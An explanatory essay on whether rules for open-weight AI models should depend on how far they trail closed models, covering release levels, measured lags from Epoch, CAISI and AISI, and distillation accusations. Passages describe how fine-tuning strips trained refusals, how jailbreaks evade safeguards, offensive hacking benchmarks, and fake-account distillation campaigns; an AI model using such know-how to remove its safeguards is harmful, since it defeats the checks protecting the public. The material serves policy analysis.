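# Should the rules for open-weight AI models depend on how far they trail closed models?

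## Open weights, closed models and the question about the gap

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. Other companies publish their weights, as Amazon did on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work that anyone can download (Amazon, 2026). Governments that regulate AI have to decide whether downloadable models need their own rules, and whether those rules should depend on how far such models trail the best private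 ones.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or through a host that the developer has licensed. Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale of seven steps, from models that no outsider can access, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to releases that include the weights, the training data and the code. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. For a regulator, the decisive step is the one at which the developer releases the weights.

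### What publication allows, and what it leaves out

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, alter it and pass it on. Ergo's licence is typical. According to *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026), it permits all of these uses, including commercial ones, subject to an acceptable use policy.

The most important of these freedoms is being able to alter the model. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training, so people with modest budgets can adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Researchers in Lausanne, for example, built a medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) takes this example from Mozilla, the non-profit behind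 the Firefox browser. Altered models then circulate too. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Companies often call such releases "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In software, open source means that anyone can read, rebuild and reuse the whole work. The Open Source Initiative, which has traditionally set the standard, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires the weights, the training code and an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against this definition and found that none supplied the data recipe. Licences can also restrict reuse. Tech.eu notes that Mistral Medium 3.5, a French model, has a commercial restriction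 tied to revenue. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium, for example, released the weights, data and training code of a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

Whether developers release more than a model's weights matters a good deal to science. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls publishing only the weights "open distribution", because outsiders still cannot see what the developer trained the model on or why it behaves as it does. The difference matters less for controlling misuse. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights but not the training data, so the regulatory problem begins when the weights are released, even if nothing else is.

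### What a developer gives up by publishing

Nobody can recall published weights. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined user can still use a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot repair those copies either. It can publish a corrected version, but people are free to ignore it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. The licence still applies, but it may do little to stop someone who already has the file. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, yet *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Llama anyway.

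The developer of an open-weight model also loses sight of how people use it. When a hospital or a bank runs the model on its own hardware, the developer receives none of the prompts, which is the main attraction for many such users. The developer therefore has no logs that could reveal an attempted crime and no account to close. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes how responsibility for security, updates and legal compliance passes to whoever runs the model. Some oversight remains because many people use open-weight models through a commercial host, which can monitor its own traffic, but a user who wants to avoid monitoring can avoid the host. Researchers have tried to mark weights so that investigators can recognise a model and others derived from it, but Bengio and colleagues report that making these marks survive later modification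 is an unsolved problem.

Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A person who downloads the weights can leave out the filters. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training on harmful examples can undo them cheaply. Users can also weaken the safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this while adapting a model for an innocent purpose, and standard tests often missed the damage.

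The most promising answer developers have to this is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that such filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It fine-tuned them adversarially to see how dangerous they could become, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it was probably right to measure what the models could do with their safeguards defeated. If developers cannot count on a model's safeguards after release, safety depends on what the model can do and on checks before publication, such as giving auditors full access or releasing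 to small groups first.

### What a closed developer can still do

After launch, the developer of a closed model can still screen requests and answers, log them, and cut off customers who misuse the service. When it finds a flaw, it can correct the model for every user at once. It can also offer different versions to different people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. A developer could not maintain this separation after publishing the weights.

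A closed developer can withdraw its model altogether, and a government can force it to do so. On 12 June 2026 a United States export-control order required Anthropic to stop serving the earlier Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, recounts that the company could not easily establish its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Businesses that relied on the model lost it without warning. For Landay, the episode illustrates the danger of letting a few companies hold such a chokepoint. It also shows how much control a regulator can have over a closed model, since no such order could have reached copies of an open-weight model on machines around the world.

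Developers' control over closed models is imperfect. Users regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Industry advocates of open weights argue in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that closed models can also suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open ones allow many people to look for faults. Theft would remove the distinction between closed and open models, because stolen weights would give a thief everything that a download gives. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers. Still, a jailbreak gets around one safeguard on a service whose owner can notice and respond, whereas nobody can respond on behalf of all users once weights are published.

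### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open-weight models, and American companies have been releasing them again. Moonshot AI and Mistral published the weights of new models within the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

| Developer | Country | A recent open-weight model | Source |
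|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Business Standard |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | PYMNTS |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | Amazon |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max | Stanford HAI |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.5 | Business Standard |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | PYMNTS |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | Amazon |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Amazon |
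| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Amazon |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Bengio and colleagues |

The main developers of closed models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three released new flagship models in November 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and three of Google's Gemini 4 models.

Companies can switch between open and closed releases. OpenAI is mainly a closed developer, but it released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. Alibaba has moved the other way with its newest flagship. TecAdmin lists Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, as available only through an API, although Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen models. "Open" and "closed" therefore describe releases better than they describe companies, and a rule written for "open-weight companies" would soon stop working as intended.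 Weights that a developer has already published also stay public if it decides to keep its next model closed.

National labels are also hard to apply. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese account of another Hugging Face report. Models of that size account for only about 1% of Hugging Face downloads where the size is known. Most downloads are of models far too small to include in a comparison with the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day.

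### Seger's two conditionals

Time's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models* (November 2024) was an early and clear statement of the question of whether rules should depend on the gap. It reported on a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then the leading open model, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch's researchers thought this delay could give policymakers and laboratories time to examine a new capability in closed models before it became available for download. Reuters had just reported that research institutions linked to the Chinese military had used an old Llama model. Many people expected Meta to release its next model, Llama 4, openly as well, which could have shrunk the gap further.

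Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told Time that if the gap kept widening, people concerned with safety at the frontier would not "have to worry so much about open ecosystems", since any new danger would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap was going to narrow, she said, they would have to think much harder about whether, how and when to regulate open development. She called that a different and difficult problem "because there's no central, regulatable entity".

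Seger was commenting on the situation in 2024, which has since changed. By late 2026 Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months on some benchmarks, 凤凰网 reported. In the same article Seger also recognized benefits of open models, crediting open communities with doing more with fewer resources and pointing to their importance for public services in India. She asked for precise accounts of how openness would lead to a given harm before anyone chose where to intervene. Her wording also concerns whether the gap is growing or shrinking, whereas a rule would more likely refer to its size, and a two-year gap is still wide even if it is closing fast.

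Her answer contains three claims, which need separate tests because any of them could be false while the others are true. The claim that a wide gap makes open models less urgent assumes that a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, whose developer can restrict it, giving the authorities time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The delay helps only if somebody uses it and the dangers that matter come from frontier models. A model well behind the frontier could still be capable enough to do serious harm.

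When the gap is narrow, a new ability first seen in a closed model gives little warning before open models have it too. This is the basis for the reverse argument, that a narrow gap makes open models an urgent concern. But the gap doesn't measure how dangerous either kind of model is, since both could be equally weak.

The claim that open development has no central entity to regulate does not depend on the gap. If true, it applies equally to a model three weeks behind the frontier and one three years behind. It would explain why open models are hard to regulate, but not when anyone should try to regulate them. Every model in the table above was first released by a named company, which weakens the claim at the time of release. Qwen's 170,000 descendants support the claim for the period after release.

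## How the gap is measured and how large it is

A rule that depends on the gap needs a figure for it, and the published figures for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Part of this spread is error, but much of it comes from evaluators measuring different things. They differ in whether they count months or points on a test, whether they test general ability or only hacking, and whether their questions are public or secret. Any of these choices can move the result by several months, about as much as the gap itself.

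### Months and points

The time lag compares dates. Take a score S on some test. If a closed model first reached S on the date T_closed(S), and an open-weight model first reached it on the date T_open(S), then:

lag(S) = T_open(S) − T_closed(S)

The score difference compares models on a single day, t. It is the best closed score up to that day, C(t), minus the best open-weight score up to that day, O(t):

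difference(t) = C(t) − O(t)

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the record scores of closed and open models form two rising staircases. The lag is the horizontal distance between them, and the score difference is the vertical distance. If the closed record rose by a steady r points a month and open models followed at a fixed delay, the score difference would be r times the lag in months, and one measure would be enough.

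In practice progress comes in jumps, so the gap can be large in months but small in points. Open-weight models took about 16 months to match GPT-4, which they did when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. But in October 2025 Epoch AI rated the same Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of summer 2024. Both can be true because the closed frontier had hardly moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attributes this to OpenAI's priorities, since its successors to GPT-4 were mainly cheaper and faster. A rule written in months could therefore have treated open models as far behind in July 2024, even though they would have counted as level under a rule written in points.

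Nobody knows the lag for the newest closed model until an open-weight model matches it. Evaluators therefore take the best available open-weight model and find the date when closed models were about as good. Almost all the figures below measure lag this way. Regulators usually want a forecast of how long open models will take to match what closed models can do today, and past lags are only a guide to that.

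### The Epoch index and its figures for May 2026

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks used to test models. Once the leading models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's index score to its expected result on that test. The index can then cover years of progress, using easy tests to help rank weak models and hard tests to help rank strong ones. It drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the May 2026 edition, the original GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.

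Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months and 8 ECI points between 1 January and 28 May 2026. On 6 April, the gap was 9.5 points between the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (148.2), and the leading closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7). It fell to about 6 points two weeks later, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 (151.6), and rose to almost 8 three days after that, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by score on the day of its release.

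The average gap of 8 points and the average lag of 4 months look inconsistent. Epoch estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of 6.4 months, and a 4-month lag should produce a gap of only 5 points.

Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates the index for each sample and checks which of two models scores higher. It counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model can therefore "catch up" while its best-estimate score is still some points lower, which shortens the measured lag. The calculation in points has no such allowance. When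 Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months, close to the 6.4 months calculated from points.

The small remainder is unsurprising, because the frontier does not advance at a constant speed. Epoch gives the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 as an example of 8 points, and OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. The choice of rule matters more. Four months earlier, on average, the best closed model was still not clearly better than the best open-weight model of early 2026, and six months earlier it had a lower score. A law that referred to "the lag" would have to state which rule defines it.

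In October 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and a difference of about 7 points. Epoch describes the gap of May 2026 as slightly larger, but the evidence for an increase is thin because the May lag lies well inside the October interval. The October estimate also averages almost three years, back to January 2023, while the May estimate covers five months. Epoch measured the horizontal distance at each score level in October, but in May it measured the gap day by day.

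The value of a point can change from one edition of the index to the next. In October 2025 Epoch illustrated its 7-point difference by comparing it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which was then nearly 6 points in its data. By May 2026 Epoch had recalculated the index, and o3 had risen from 144 to 147 while GPT-5 remained at 150. A rule covering every model within five points of GPT-5 would have excluded o3 under the first edition and included it under the second, although the model had not changed.

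### Public tests and private ones

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. One example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the independent analyst yaroslavvb (2026) used scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmark comparisons. On that index, V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released 2.2 months earlier. This is the smallest lag among the 23 open-weight models in yaroslavvb's series, each of which beat every earlier open model.

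The United States government reached a very different figure. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the same model in April and estimated that it was about 8 months behind. DeepSeek's own published results, which CAISI also examined, made V4 Pro look about as capable as closed models from two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, from August 2025.

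CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

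The individual results explain why a developer and a government tester could disagree so much about one model.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
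| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro is close to the leaders on the first three tests and far behind on the last three. One explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily towards public benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this plausible, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short as a result. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the hacking challenges are also public and V4 Pro trails badly on them, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics test is too easy to separate strong models, since there is little room above 97%, so a benchmark suite can also understate the gap when its tests are old.

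One independent analysis in 2026 tried to isolate the effect by sorting 17 benchmarks into nine public and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each of several score thresholds. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones, so the public tests understated it by almost half. However, some of the "private" tests are only partly private, and closed developers have had access to material from some of them. That access would raise closed models' scores and make the lag on private tests look longer.

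Private testing can also exaggerate the gap when another company hosts the model. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run its model through a company that promises not to keep the data. If that company has set the model up badly, the model scores lower than it should, and the fault can be hard to notice. CAISI guarded against this more carefully than most evaluators. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights, ran the model on cloud servers they controlled and checked that they could reproduce the developer's results on two public tests. They had used the same kind of check on V4 Pro. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to account for the 8-month figure.

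Small details of test set-up still affect the measured gap. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used the format, but an evaluator who did not know about it would have recorded a wider gap.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it two months behind at most. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench and level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind. yaroslavvb's series gives 3.4 months for the same model. CAISI's figures deserve the most weight because it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, kept some of them secret and had no product to sell. However, CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed with open, so its figures measure the open-weight lag only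 while the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### A different lag for each skill

A regulator worried about hacking needs to know how far open-weight models trail in hacking specifically, which may differ from their general lag. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, and it published its first analysis of this lag in July 2026. The analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test.

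The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They range from tasks for a data analyst with no security training to tasks for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

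The second kind, which AISI calls a cyber range, is a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The main range has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

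This gives AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the longer figure for the ranges as weaker evidence, since it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lacked persistence on a long task. The ranges also have no active defenders. But real attacks consist of many steps, so the longer lag may be more relevant. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

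CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's narrow tasks, which also put the model about level with Opus 4.6. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a longer estimate of the lag, putting Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. This does not show that the lag grew over the summer, because AISI's tasks are broader than Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can construct an exploit, meaning a working method of using a known flaw.

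The gap varies most between skills for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cloutier and colleagues ran it on tests of long office and programming jobs, and suggest that it may score higher than Claude Fable 5, then one of the two strongest closed models. They still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because they consider benchmarks an imperfect guide to real use. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. So there could be no gap for a company choosing an office assistant but a large one for a government worried about exploits.

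There are fewer measurements of the gap outside hacking and coding. Epoch tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. None of these organisations has published a lag for help with biological weapons, the other danger that governments mention most often. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

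### Closed models missing from the comparison

All these lags depend on which closed models the evaluator can test. The ECI includes only models with enough public results, and Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. If an unreleased closed model is more capable than the released ones, the true gap is wider than the measured gap.

For its July report, CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, without the filters normally applied to such a model. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs and counts the steps each model completes towards full control. The open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, and GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, completed 41%. Mythos Preview completed 57%. Including the restricted model widens the gap from about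 19 percentage points to about 36, even though what open-weight models can do is unchanged.

Closed models can also finish training months before their release, so measuring from the release date may understate the lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. For Anthropic's newer generation, they assume that training of Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the related Fable model went on general sale. Measuring from the end of training could therefore add almost four months to the lag. But open-weight developers also take time to prepare a release, so the proper correction is the difference between the two delays, and outsiders don't know either delay precisely.

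The right frontier to measure against depends on the purpose. It makes sense to count every closed model that someone responsible can test, including those the public can't use, when judging how much warning closed models give of a new danger. But only models people can already use should count when judging what an open release adds to the tools they have. The same open-weight model may be four months behind by one measure and considerably further behind by the other.

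Missing results for open-weight models can instead make the gap look too large. In October 2025 Epoch said its estimate of the current gap was probably too large because it had not yet tested two recent open models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, on enough benchmarks. Its data for May 2026 still listed DeepSeek V4 Pro without a score. New open and closed models take weeks or months to enter an index, so a regulator relying on an index would often have to decide before the latest scores existed.

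### Models that fit on a home computer

The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centres. Anyone can download such a model, but they need to rent or own expensive hardware to use it at full strength. This is a minor obstacle for a company or a state, but it can be a serious one for a person working alone.

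The lag for models that fit on a consumer graphics card is therefore measured separately. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that such models take a year or less to match an earlier frontier model. This figure is an upper limit, so it is not directly comparable with the average of three or four months for open-weight models of any size. It is also older than the other estimates here, and Epoch has said its coverage of smaller models is patchier because it prioritizes testing frontier models.

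Even so, it suggests that an ability spreads in two stages, first to anyone with access to a server, within several months, and later to anyone with a good gaming computer. Rules aimed at hosting companies could still have some effect between the two stages, but after the second a user doesn't need a hosting company.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2024

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
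|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as Time reported | November 2024 | Best open and closed models, before the ECI existed | About 12 months; 16 for Llama 3.1 405B to match GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months (7 points) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five domains, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points); 6 under the strict rule |
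| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to match the first "agentic" closed models | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face, as 凤凰网 reported | Late 2026 | Some benchmarks | 2 to 5 months |

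The last column can't be read as a trend, because nearly every row uses a different method. For instance, Epoch's estimate fell from about 12 months to 3 between its first two entries partly because it switched to a new index, a new averaging period and a lenient rule for when a model counts as having caught up. Only a series that uses one method throughout can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and few such series exist.

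Three of them suggest that the gap has narrowed. Using Artificial Analysis scores, yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and has since fallen to 2–3.5 months. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of these models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and conclude that in each era open-weight models take half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

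That last claim is weaker than it sounds because it rests on three cases chosen by the analysts. For the reasoning era, they give a gap of 8.5 months, the time from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1. For the era of agents, they give 4.8 months if the starting point is Opus 4.5, and 6 months if it is GPT-5.2, which did better on their tests. A gap of 4.8 months is a little over half of 8.5, but 6 months is about 70% of it. Their method also measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the closed developers have released better ones.

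Other evidence suggests that the gap has not narrowed, or has even widened. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on these tasks, and they had still not matched o1-preview 11 months after its release. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and then grew, on both public and private tests. Epoch's index shows no clear change.

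This conflict arises partly from the different starting dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The gap in yaroslavvb's series is widest at V3. In the 17-benchmark analysis it is narrowest at R1, because on several tests R1 passed scores that o1-preview had reached only about four months earlier. A trend measured from V3 therefore tends to show the gap shrinking, while one measured from R1, released less than a month later, tends to show it growing.

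Open-weight models in 2026 probably take less time to match a leading closed model than they took to match GPT-4. The more careful tests are consistent with a lag of four to eight months behind generally released closed models in mid-2026, and the lag in hacking ability is in the same range. The evidence does not settle whether the lag has been growing or shrinking since early 2025. A rule that depended on that trend, as Seger's two conditionals do, would have had no agreed factual basis for almost two years.

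Past lags also don't show how soon open-weight models will match the newest closed ones. AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that GLM-5.2's four-month lag behind an earlier generation does not predict how quickly an open-weight model will make the same jumps.

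## What narrows the gap and what widens it

A forecast of when open-weight models will match the newest closed ones depends on what produces the lag. Open-weight developers catch up partly by training on the answers of stronger models and by reusing methods others have published. They fall behind when they can't get enough computing power. The gap also widens or narrows when a company changes its mind about publishing. In 2026 the United States government and leading closed developers set out to slow the Chinese companies that make most of the strongest open-weight models, so policy now accounts for part of the gap.

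### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

Training on a stronger model's outputs saves computing power. A model that learns a hard programming task by trial and error may use computing time on many failed attempts before it produces a solution worth learning from. A stronger model can supply that solution right away. It can also write new practice tasks for the weaker model or grade its attempts. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows how the model reached its answer.

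A follower that relies on distillation tends to approach the leader without overtaking it. Its training examples show only what the stronger model can already do, and it can't collect them until that model is available, when the leader is usually already working on a successor. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also concluded in a July 2026 company statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. A follower might still overtake the leader by learning from several models and adding ideas of its own.

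### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
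| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over large networks of fake accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a follower can begin copying a closed model within a day of its release.

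*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that none of the three companies had answered CNN's request for comment. Moonshot did respond to a later accusation. In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused it of stealing American technology, and officials said the models it had distilled included Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who noted that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

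Xian's dates make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, even though Anthropic had briefly sold it in June. They are little evidence for or against distillation from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had alleged in February. Other researchers objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so copying it isn't theft. Even if they are right about the law, distillation may have narrowed the gap.

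The accusations grew in September. Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, about twelve times its February count, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, named six Chinese companies in an advisory. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that it threatened countermeasures.

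Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, has long supported chip controls, and relies on logs that outsiders cannot check. Some evidence comes from other sources, though. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian news report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models.

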